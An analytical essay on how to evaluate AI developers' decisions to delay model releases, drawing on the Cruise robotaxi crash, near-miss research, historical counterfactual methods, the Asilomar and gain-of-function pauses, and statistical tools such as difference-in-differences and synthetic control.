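A single vivid accident can outweigh a lot of statistics, as happened to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison of its taxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The robotaxis had fewer accidents and injuries, no deaths, and 94% fewer at-fault accidents. About a week later a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet and leaving her critically injured. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere.

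Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, regard this as a case in which one event overrode a considerable net benefit. The accident did not contradict the statistics, and they see little sign that overall safety rates much influenced the withdrawal. If the statistics were right, suspending the taxis sent passengers back to human drivers, who had more accidents.

Their explanation is that people notice the harm an AI system causes far more often than the harm it prevents. They illustrate this with invented numbers for software that helps doctors find cancer. A later review has an 80% chance of revealing that a doctor missed a tumour because of the software, but there is only a 1% chance that anyone documents that the software helped a doctor find one. The software more than doubles the value of the diagnoses, from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale, but a clinic that also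 has to bear the blame ends up with 0.15 and would do better without the software.

The benefits and harms of delaying a model are both hard to identify afterward. Investigators may be able to trace an attack to a model that a company released early, but nobody can point to an attack that a delay prevented, or to one that defenders would have stopped if they had received the model sooner.

There is also a good case for California's reaction. Cruise's taxis ran the same software, so any of them might have dragged a pedestrian in that situation, and a comparison based on ordinary driving couldn't show how they would behave in such an unusual crash. The absence of deaths was weak evidence of safety, because American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles and Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a few million. The state's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety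 information, saying the company had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report with federal regulators about the crash.

On that evidence, it was reasonable to suspend the permits until Cruise had fixed the software and accounted for its conduct. The evidence did not show that robotaxis were more dangerous than human drivers. The crash also doesn't fully explain why General Motors gave up on robotaxis about a year later, since the company cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

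### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organisations learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because managers count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and a third researcher later found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then take greater risks, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

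NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank on many flights, and because the shuttles returned safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Research by Peter Madsen, reported in Design World, found that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Staff were reporting few near misses at the time Columbia flew.

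Whether a near miss is reassuring depends on what prevented the disaster. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, explains that people can view the same event as "resilient", because good preparation prevented the accident, or "vulnerable", because only luck did. An evaluator can often tell which view is right by asking what stopped the harm and whether it would work again. If a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon, the filter has worked, although the request also shows that somebody is trying. If nobody happened to exploit the 11-month gap in Anthropic's screening for chemical and biological misuse, that was luck, and it doesn't show that the screening was unnecessary.

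A near miss can raise the estimated risk a great deal without anyone coming to harm. Suppose

risk per release = chance the main safeguard fails × chance nothing else stops the harm

Before any releases, the developer estimates a 1% chance that the main safeguard fails and a 10% chance that such a failure leads to disaster, which gives a risk of 0.1%. The safeguard then fails in two of ten releases, but luck prevents harm both times, so someone counting only disasters would record ten successes. Taken at face value, that record puts the safeguard's failure rate at 20% and the risk at 2%, which is 20 times the original estimate.

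### When the judge has a stake

Developers usually judge their own restraint, as Amodei did with his list of nine decisions. Roese and Vohs note that people tend to take credit for success and blame others for failure. After a failure, those who felt in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. If this general finding holds for AI, developers will understate how foreseeable an accident was and their critics will overstate it. Rivals also have a reason to dismiss a competitor's delay as marketing, because doing so spares them pressure to delay too.

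A delay can also have several causes. A company may be worried about misuse and also be short of computing power or have an unfinished product. Announcing only the safety reason would be misleading even if the worry were sincere.

The motive for a pacing decision is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Suppose a company holds a model back for four months only because it lacks the chips to serve customers. If defenders use those months to repair their software, the delay makes people safer even though nobody intended it to.

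Evidence of motive is more useful for working out what would have happened without the safety policy. If the chip shortage would have forced the same four-month delay anyway, the policy deserves no credit for the result. Internal schedules and purchase orders could establish this better than public statements. Motive also helps predict the company's next decision, because a company that waited only for chips will probably stop waiting once it has them.

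### The case for judging by results

Despite these biases, there are good reasons to judge developers by results. One is that results become informative when decisions repeat. In the example at the start of this section, 14 good results in a row would bring the probability that the developer was reckless below 5%, provided the developer was equally careful or careless every time and the results were independent.

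Accountability is another reason to judge by results. Baron and Hershey accept that judges may have to rely on results when they know little else, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive them. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has an incentive to be careful even if no outsider ever sees its tests. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, a reckless release with a 20% chance of causing one has an expected cost of $200 million, while a careful release with a 1% chance has an expected cost of $10 million. Judging developers only by what they knew could instead discourage testing, because a company that never tests for a dangerous ability can truthfully say it didn't know the model had it.

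These arguments work best for frequent and limited harms, such as fraud. They are much weaker for catastrophes, because comparable pacing decisions are few and models keep growing more capable. Liability is also much less effective when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

When a developer pleads ignorance, it is better to judge it by what it could reasonably have found out than by results. Roese and Vohs point out that the law in many countries already judges defendants this way. Under that standard, skipping an obvious test counts against a company whether or not anything goes wrong. The standard is hard to apply fairly after a disaster, since hindsight bias makes jurors overestimate what a defendant could have foreseen. Results can still help evaluators decide where to investigate. But an evaluator who investigated only disasters would miss four out of five reckless releases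 in the example, so some decisions that turned out well need the same scrutiny.

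## How do historians argue about what would have happened otherwise?

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, traces historians' arguments about what would have happened otherwise back to Herodotus, who thought Persia would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had lost the Battle of Salamis in 480 BC. Political scientists have since worked out rules for such arguments, mostly to explain wars and revolutions. The rules also suit pacing decisions, because those decisions are few and each has its own history.

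Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run an experiment have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can look for real cases in which the supposed cause was missing, or they can imagine the same case without it.

### Building a counterfactual

Tetlock and Belkin (2020) set out the best-known rules in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, first published in 1996. They ask historians to state exactly what changes and what follows from it, to keep the argument logically consistent, and to alter as few known facts as possible. The reasoning should also agree with established theories and statistics, and rest on generalisations that hold in other cases.

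Stating the change exactly is harder than it sounds. People often claim that there would have been no First World War if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914. But he could have survived because the gunman missed, because the gunman hit only the archduke's wife, or because nobody tried to kill him, and Levy points out that Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. The supposed result must be stated just as exactly, because "no war" could mean no war that summer or no war for years, and the war in question could be a local one with Serbia or a world war.

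The answer can also depend on how the change comes about. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) considers a breakfast with no oatmeal in the kitchen. Virmajoki would have eaten bread instead if the children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if nobody had gone shopping, since there would have been no bread either. Virmajoki recommends imagining the kitchen without oatmeal but otherwise unchanged. Similarly, a developer might have skipped a delay because its safety tests went well or because it ignored them, and an evaluator has to choose which of these scenarios to compare with what actually happened.

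The philosopher David Lewis made this idea precise in 1973. He ranked all the ways the world could have been by how closely they resemble the actual world. In his definition, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. The definition leaves open how to measure closeness in practice, so historians default to changing as little as they can.

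Some counterfactuals require a much smaller change to history than others. A few hundred more votes for Al Gore in Florida would have made him US president in 2001, so imagining whether he would have invaded Iraq requires only a small change. Whether a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War is harder to judge, because whatever made the country democratic would have altered much else. Levy thinks an option is a better starting point for a counterfactual the closer leaders came to choosing it. Fearon likewise expects specific policy decisions to be easier to vary than large forces such as nationalism. Pacing decisions are specific choices, and companies often keep records of the release dates they considered.

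A small change does not always produce a different result. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, public opinion, and American intelligence failures, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too.

Changing one thing can also force other things to change. Fearon uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "cotenability" for the requirement that the imagined change could coexist with everything else the argument assumes. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have developed substitutes, including the car. Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology for cars could also have built railways. It would be the same mistake to imagine that a company released its model without delay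 but completed months of safety tests first.

To argue that a change would have led to a particular result, historians have to rely on a general claim about how people or institutions behave, and they need evidence from elsewhere to support that claim. A company that says a rival would have rushed ahead should be able to point to rivals that did so in similar circumstances. Levy admits that the study of international relations has produced few firm laws, so historians often have to rely on narrower generalisations and on documents that record what leaders intended to do.

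Each step added to a counterfactual makes its conclusion less certain. If a story needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Events can also return to their old course after a change. Many people see an attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 as the trigger for US escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, meaning that if one hadn't come along, another soon would have. Similarly, holding back an AI model may achieve little if a rival is about to release a similar one.

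Levy uses 1914 to show how two careful people can reach opposite conclusions. Richard Ned Lebow argues that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had even more reason to fight before it happened. To decide between the two arguments, he would first ask whether the other pressures for war in 1914 would have lasted another two or three years.

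Even a sound counterfactual can identify a trivial cause. Pascal remarked that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, since Mark Antony might not have fallen for her. That reasoning could make her nose a cause of the First World War. Fearon suggests that a cause should also make the result more likely than the alternatives, and her nose made that war no more likely than countless other possible histories.

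### The case against might-have-beens

Many historians distrust counterfactual history. E. H. Carr called it a parlour game, and Richard Evans found wishful thinking throughout it. Levy summarizes Carr's complaint as being that historians choose turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed, and tend to reach conclusions that suit them.

The usual reply is that historians need counterfactuals to explain the past. Carr himself called history a study of causes, and saying that one event caused another normally implies that the second would have been less likely without the first. People in the past also made choices by imagining where each option would lead, so a historian who ignores those imagined futures will misunderstand the choices. This reply answers Carr's charge that the questions are idle, but it does much less to address wishful thinking, because historians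 can need counterfactuals and still be biased in how they use them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has found plenty of such bias among experts. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes asking specialists in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to answer yes and liberals no. The answers matched ideology so closely that the question could have been used in a test of political views. Both sides accepted that Reagan could easily have died when a gunman shot him in 1981, and disagreed only about what would have followed. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which the researchers invent the data for the control group.

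In other work, Tetlock asked specialists to imagine that newly opened archives had produced evidence on such questions. They found more fault with the research when its conclusions went against their own views.

Imagining alternatives also reduced hindsight bias in one of Tetlock's studies, but it can lead people to assign too much probability to them. When people thought about several ways the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have turned violent, they gave the possible endings probabilities that added up to well over 100%. An evaluator who has imagined three disasters that a delay might have prevented should check that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 100% before relying on any of them.

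*Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a reply to this research, argues that specific evidence can still settle some cases. If Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers probably wouldn't have seized power, because there is no sign that any other party seriously considered a coup like his. *Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes testing historians' judgement by asking them to predict what new archives or excavations will reveal, then scoring their answers when the evidence arrives. A good score would be a reason to trust a historian's reading of an incomplete record, but weaker support for the same historian's account of what would have happened otherwise, since no archive records events that didn't happen.

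### Looking for traces

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that the claim and each rival explanation would usually have left if true, so it suits cases such as Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022. The evaluator writes down the claim and its main rivals and works out what evidence to expect under each before looking for it.

Suppose a company says it delayed a model because the model failed a safety test, while critics say the company had run out of chips. Political scientists sort the possible evidence into four types of test.

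- A hoop test is one that a true claim should pass. The safety test has to have taken place before the company changed the release date. If it came afterwards, the company's explanation is almost certainly wrong, but the right order of events doesn't prove much.
- A smoking-gun test gives strong support if the evidence turns up. An example is a private e-mail in which the executive who changed the date gives the failed test as the reason. Plenty of true explanations leave no such e-mail, so its absence does only modest damage.
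- A doubly decisive test can either confirm the claim or sink it. A complete record of the meeting at which the company chose the new date might do this.
- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the odds slightly. It might be a report that engineers were worried at the time.

Bayes' rule turns these descriptions into numbers. In its simplest form,

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

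Someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.3 starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by three, to about 1.29. The probability is then 1.29/2.29, or about 0.56.

The table uses the same starting probability of 30% and invented chances for each test.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability if the evidence turns up | Probability if it does not |
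|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |

The chances are the evaluator's own estimates, so it's worth trying several values. If the evidence in the first example were only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability would rise to 0.46. If it were five times as likely, the probability would rise to 0.68. Evaluators also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If three independent witnesses each gave evidence that was three times as likely if the claim is true, the probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.92. If two of them were repeating what they heard from the third, it would rise only to 0.56.

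### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974 biologists paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The surviving record is good enough to try these methods on. Grace (2015) studied the episode in *The Asilomar Conference* to see what it could teach people preparing for risks from AI.

Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus with bacterial DNA in 1972. Berg planned to put the result into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described methods that made such combinations much easier. Scientists there began to imagine self-spreading pieces of DNA that carried toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer genes, as David Baltimore, who helped organise the later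 Asilomar meeting, recalls in NIH's *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (2022). The scientists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

The academy set up a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium. It asked researchers not to give bacteria new toxin genes or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and not to insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. It also urged caution about joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Grace found that researchers everywhere complied.

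The moratorium lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria that were not supposed to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding in June 1976, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

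To judge what the moratorium achieved, we need an alternative to compare it with. A useful one is that Berg's committee called for a meeting but not for a moratorium. This is a modest change, since some scientists opposed the pause at the time, and it isolates the decision we want to judge. A different result in the 1973 conference's vote on whether to publish the scientists' letter would also be a small change, but a less useful one. The vote passed by only 48 to 42, so the letter would have stayed private if four people had switched sides. But the academy would still have received the letter and could still have appointed the committee, so very little might have changed.

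The claim that the moratorium delayed research easily passes its tests. It requires that researchers would have been able and willing to do the experiments without the moratorium. Boyer's methods had made many of the experiments simple, and Grace reports that scientists had important ones on hold. Worry alone might have stopped some laboratories, as it had stopped Berg's, but it is hard to believe that every competing group would have waited seven months without a common request.

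The claim that the moratorium prevented an outbreak fails a hoop test, because it requires the research to have been dangerous, and scientists now widely agree that it was fairly safe. If it was safe only because of the rules, accidents should have become more common as the NIH relaxed them, and there is no sign that they did.

Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real, which is closer to asking whether they were good insurance. They would probably have helped, but how much depends on the kind of accident. Suppose dangerous bacteria escaped about once a month and the rules halved the chance. If the bacteria caused brief stomach aches, the rules would prevent half of the harm. If a single escape could destroy civilisation, the rules would delay the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their makers believed.

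A better argument for the episode is that it made laboratories safer in general. Researchers from other fields had been moving into the new work without training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked experienced colleagues. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both list better physical precautions among Asilomar's most important results. Berg had a stake in the answer, but Church was not at the meeting. Still, an earlier meeting at Asilomar had already dealt with the hazards of tumour viruses, so laboratories might have improved anyway, though later. The improvement also came mainly from the rules, which scientists could have written without first stopping any experiments.

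Some kind of federal guidelines on recombinant DNA research would probably have been written even without the Asilomar meeting, though the scientists there shaped what went into them. Berg's committee had asked the NIH to set up an advisory group on the subject, and the NIH did so in October 1974, four months before the meeting.

The scientists may have headed off a law by regulating themselves. Many of them feared legislation, and the US Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s without passing any. But by then new evidence had made the research look less dangerous, which could also explain why the bills failed. Someone who began with a probability of 0.3 that self-regulation made the difference, and thought the bills were 1.5 times as likely to fail if it did, would end up at only 0.39. Testimony from legislators that they dropped a bill because of the NIH rules would be much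 stronger evidence. Self-regulation didn't satisfy the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which imposed its own temporary ban.

Some of Asilomar's consequences may have been harmful. Baltimore told Grace that worry about engineered biological weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural ones, which he considers more effective even now. In *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an organiser of a later meeting argues that Asilomar encouraged people to equate physical containment with safety. Containment is little help with organisms that scientists intend to release, such as genetically modified crops.

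Whether the moratorium was wise is a separate question, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that the danger was small. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind and voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar. The safe outcome doesn't prove him right, because Berg's committee could have thought disaster unlikely and still been justified in asking for a delay of some months while scientists found out more.

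### Two later pauses in virus research

Few later cases resemble this one closely. *On Asilomars* uses "Asilomar" for any process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until they have met to discuss the issues, and it finds at least two, and several other contenders. Two pauses in virus research are useful comparisons because researchers imposed the first on themselves and the US government imposed the second.

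In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the same way as people, so this raised fears of a pandemic. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss them.

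The pause lasted a year. The board withdrew its objection to full publication after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in 2012. In January 2013 the researchers declared that work could restart in countries that had settled the conditions for it. Researchers with US funding had to wait until the following month, when the American government issued new rules requiring a special review before it would pay for such experiments.

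The pause postponed follow-up experiments, but it can't have prevented the first ferret-transmissible viruses, which already existed, and it didn't keep the methods secret. The claim that it led to better rules passes a hoop test, because new rules appeared before American work resumed. But the advisory board had been examining the papers before the pause began, so officials might have written the rules anyway. Internal records showing when they started drafting and whether the pause changed their plans would help settle this.

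The second pause began in October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at US government laboratories. The government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The government also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a new review process for research that might create a potential pandemic virus.

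Because the government controlled the money, the order almost certainly held up the projects without exemptions. Its effect on the amount of such research worldwide is less clear, as it didn't bind foreign laboratories that had no American grants. The exemptions provide some evidence of the pause's drawbacks. Five of them concerned MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East, and researchers had complained that the pause was delaying work on the laboratory animals they needed to test treatments.

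During the pause, officials commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments. The government's advisers used the resulting report, which was more than 1,000 pages long, in recommending new rules. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined those rules and found that they didn't define clearly enough which research needed a review. Both studies were useful for deciding what to fund next, but neither estimated what would have happened from 2014 to 2017 without the pause, and no official study appears to have done so since.

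The absence of an outbreak from those laboratories can't establish what would have happened otherwise. If each of the 11 projects that stayed on hold had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic (a figure invented for illustration), running all of them for three years would still have ended without one about 97% of the time (0.999^33 ≈ 0.97). Avoiding the other 3% chance of a pandemic could easily justify the lost research.

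## Can statistics supply the missing comparison?

Historians mostly reason from the case itself to judge what would have happened without a decision, while statisticians estimate it from people or places the decision didn't affect. Economists routinely use two standard methods for this, difference-in-differences and synthetic control, to evaluate taxes, laws and health programmes.

### Comparing changes

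Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a developer launches a voice-cloning model in Denmark but delays the launch in Norway for a year out of concern about telephone fraud. The invented figures below are frauds reported per 100,000 people.

| Country | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
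| Norway (launch delayed) | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Denmark (launch on time) | 40 | 60 | +20 |

effect of the delay = (55 − 50) − (60 − 40) = −15

Fraud in Norway rose by 5, so someone who looked only at Norway might conclude that the delay had failed. Comparing the two countries only in the second year gives a gap of 5, which is too small because Norway had more fraud to begin with. Subtracting one country's change from the other's removes any difference between them that stays constant, such as how readily people report fraud. It also removes anything that changes both countries equally, such as a new kind of scam unrelated to the model.

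The calculation assumes that fraud in Norway would also have risen by 20, to 70, if the developer had launched there on time. This is the parallel-trends assumption. If Norwegian banks were already tightening their checks, and fraud would have risen by only 10, the delay prevented 5 frauds per 100,000 people instead of 15. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the on-time launch never happened. Researchers usually check whether fraud rates in the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but the rates might still have diverged later.

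The word "parallel" is also ambiguous, because it can mean an equal rise in number or an equal rise in percentage. Fraud in Denmark rose by 20, or 50%. If fraud in Norway would have risen by the same percentage without the delay, it would have reached 75, and the delay prevented 20 frauds. Evaluators should choose between the two meanings before they see which one makes the decision look better.

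The method cancels out constant differences between groups, so it seems well suited to the selection problem described earlier, in which developers delay the models that are most dangerous anyway. But a model can't be used in attacks before it exists, so a new model has no earlier attack rate to subtract. The comparison has to use something that existed before the decision, such as a country or a group of users. Selection can bias this comparison too. If the developer delayed the Norwegian launch because fraud had started to rise faster in Norway than in Denmark, the trends were not parallel and the delay will look less useful than it was.

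### Building a stand-in for California

When no single place makes a good comparison, synthetic control builds one by combining several. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to study the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. Its best-known application is a 2010 paper by Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller about smoking in California.

In 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. Cigarette sales then fell, but they had already been falling, and they were falling in other states too. Researchers looking for a comparison started with a donor pool of 38 states, leaving out the District of Columbia and 11 states that had brought in large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own. On average the 38 states were a poor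 match, selling about 114 packs per person in 1988 compared with 90 in California.

The method gives each donor state a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. For any year,

synthetic California's sales = w₁ × sales in state 1 + w₂ × sales in state 2 + … + w₃₈ × sales in state 38

A computer searches for the weights that make this mix most like California before the programme began. The researchers matched the two on cigarette prices, income, the share of young people, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The result was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut, with almost no weight on the other 33 states.

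The next step is to check how closely the mix matched the real state before the decision. Synthetic California had tracked the real state well since 1970, and in 1988 it sold 91.6 packs per person, compared with the real figure of 90.1. A mix that follows California for 19 years probably responds to the same influences, so it is reasonable to expect it to keep doing so. If the fit had been poor, there would have been no good reason to trust the mix after 1988.

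The estimated effect in each later year is then the gap between the two lines:

effect = real California's sales − synthetic California's sales

By 2000 the real state sold about 42 packs per person and the synthetic one about 68, so the programme had reduced sales by about 26 packs per person a year.

A gap of that size might still be an accident. To find out, the researchers ran a placebo test, in which they repeated the whole procedure for each of the 38 donor states as if it had started a programme in 1989. None of them had, so their gaps show how wrong the method can be when there is nothing to find. Some states had large gaps simply because no mix of other states had ever matched them. The researchers therefore divided the average squared gap after 1988 by the average squared gap before it:

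ratio = average squared gap after the decision ÷ average squared gap before the decision

California's ratio was about 130, the highest of all 39 states. If the programme had had no effect, and each state were equally likely to rank first, the probability of California ranking first would have been 1/39, or about 2.6%. This is not the probability that the programme had no effect. The calculation also treats California as if it had been chosen at random, which it was not.

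Interference (one case's decision changing the results of others) could have made the estimate too large or too small. Nevada borders California and made up almost a quarter of the synthetic state. Californians who drove there for cheaper cigarettes would have lowered recorded sales at home and raised them in Nevada, widening the gap without anyone smoking less. If California's campaign also discouraged smoking in nearby states, the gap would be too small. The estimate covers the combined effect of the tax, education and advertising, so it can't show which of them worked. Pacing decisions usually combine several measures too, since a company that delays a model often also tests it further and improves its filters.

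### A lockdown that Sweden did not have

Synthetic control can also estimate what restraint would have achieved in a place that did without it. A critic who says that a developer should have paused needs such an estimate. Benjamin Born, Alexander Dietrich and Gernot Müller produced one for Sweden, which did not lock down in the spring of 2020 when most of Europe did. They built a synthetic Sweden from European countries that had locked down, and matched its course of infections before the lockdowns to the real Sweden's.

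Their first version, published in May 2020, found no systematic difference between infections in the real Sweden and in the synthetic one, suggesting that a lockdown would have changed little. The version published in the journal *PLOS ONE* in April 2021 used data for a longer period and estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced infections by about 75% and deaths by about 38%.

The later version also explains why the first found so little. The effect of a lockdown took three to four weeks to appear, and in May 2020 only a few weeks of data existed. The match before the lockdowns was close, but a good fit beforehand doesn't show how long an effect will take to appear.

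Sweden's lockdown effect appeared quickly, but criminals may need months to learn what a new AI model can do for them, so an early estimate could miss most of the harm that a delay prevented. A later estimate could capture more of it, but several rivals will probably have released new models by then. The longer the evaluator waits, the less of the gap between the actual outcome and the statistical comparison is due to the original decision.

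Data on people's movements showed that Swedes chose to go out much less even without a lockdown, though they cut back less than people did under lockdown. The 38% is therefore the effect of a lockdown on top of the caution Swedes were already showing. Similarly, a developer that refuses to announce a pause may still slow down when its staff get worried, and comparing it with developers that paused would show only what the formal pause added.

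### Why six developers are not enough

Suppose one frontier developer delays a model and an evaluator uses five rivals as the donor pool. The placebo test ranks six companies, so the smallest probability it can produce is 1/6, or about 17%, even if the delaying company's gap is a hundred times larger than any other. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator would need 19 donors. A longer record before the decision would improve the fit but wouldn't lower the 1/6 minimum.

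Good weights may not exist either. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a synthetic company can never score higher than its best donor. If the company that delays has the most capable model in the world, every mix of its rivals will be less capable. A mix of Utah and Nevada could resemble California because California's sales were within the range of the other states' sales.

The more serious problem is that rivals react to a delay. In the invented example below, each company's models would be involved in 10 serious attacks a year if none of the six companies delayed. One company delays, which reduces its figure to 6. The evaluator compares this with the five rivals' average.

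| How the rivals respond | Attacks, delaying company | Attacks, each rival | Estimated effect | True change across all six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| They carry on as before | 6 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| They rush, and take over its users | 6 | 12 | −6 | +6 |
| They copy the delay | 6 | 6 | 0 | −24 |

The estimate is correct only when the rivals ignore the decision. When they rush, the evaluator credits the delay with preventing six attacks, although it caused six. When they copy it, the evaluator finds no effect, although this is the best result of the three. A comparison with rivals is therefore a poor test of Amodei's race to the top, because it shows less of the strategy's effect the better the strategy works.

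Many important outcomes are also shared worldwide. A hacker in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third, and a catastrophe that reached everyone would leave no unaffected group for comparison. Both methods subtract whatever happens to the comparison group, so if a delay makes everyone safer by the same amount, the estimated effect is zero.

### Countries, users and projects

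Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by comparing units more numerous than developers, such as countries, where companies often launch the same product at different times. According to *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), Google's chatbot Bard became available in the European Union only in July 2023, and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024. Comparisons between countries suit harms that stay mostly within a border, such as fraud in a language that few people speak elsewhere.

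There are even more firms to compare. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events such as code changes and meetings. It found that the tools made programmers more productive but raised the firms' output by less, partly because checking the new code became a bottleneck. A sample of 718 firms is large enough for the placebo test. But the firms chose when to adopt the tools, so selection could still bias the comparison.

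An evaluator could also compare people who had access to a model with people who didn't, or compare the number of serious flaws found in software projects whose maintainers had early access with the number found in projects whose maintainers had to wait. Interference is weaker between two projects than between two frontier developers, but some remains because programmers reuse each other's code, so a repair in one project can protect hundreds of others.

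Comparisons between smaller units also capture fewer of a decision's effects. A comparison of Norway and Denmark might show that a delay reduced telephone fraud in Norway. It can't show whether the delay made a rival speed up, since that would affect both countries, and it provides little evidence about catastrophe.

Selection is easiest to rule out in a natural experiment, where someone other than the developer imposes an interruption for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Developers could create better experiments by deliberately staggering access, but evaluators of past decisions have to use the interruptions that happened. Governments have imposed two, one in Italy in 2023 and one in the United States in 2026.

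### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after addressing the authority's objections. Economists quickly saw that GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, had a public record of what Italian developers did while ChatGPT was unavailable.

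Within three weeks of the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) had compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Its preferred measure of output was the release, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. The difference disappeared over the next three working days.

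The headline figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Users without an organisation showed no change, and neither did broader measures such as total activity. The main results contain 16 estimates of the ban's effect (four measures, two groups of users and two periods), and only the drop in releases is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the ban had no effect and the 16 tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56). The tests overlap, so the true probability is different, but one significant result among 16 is still weak evidence.

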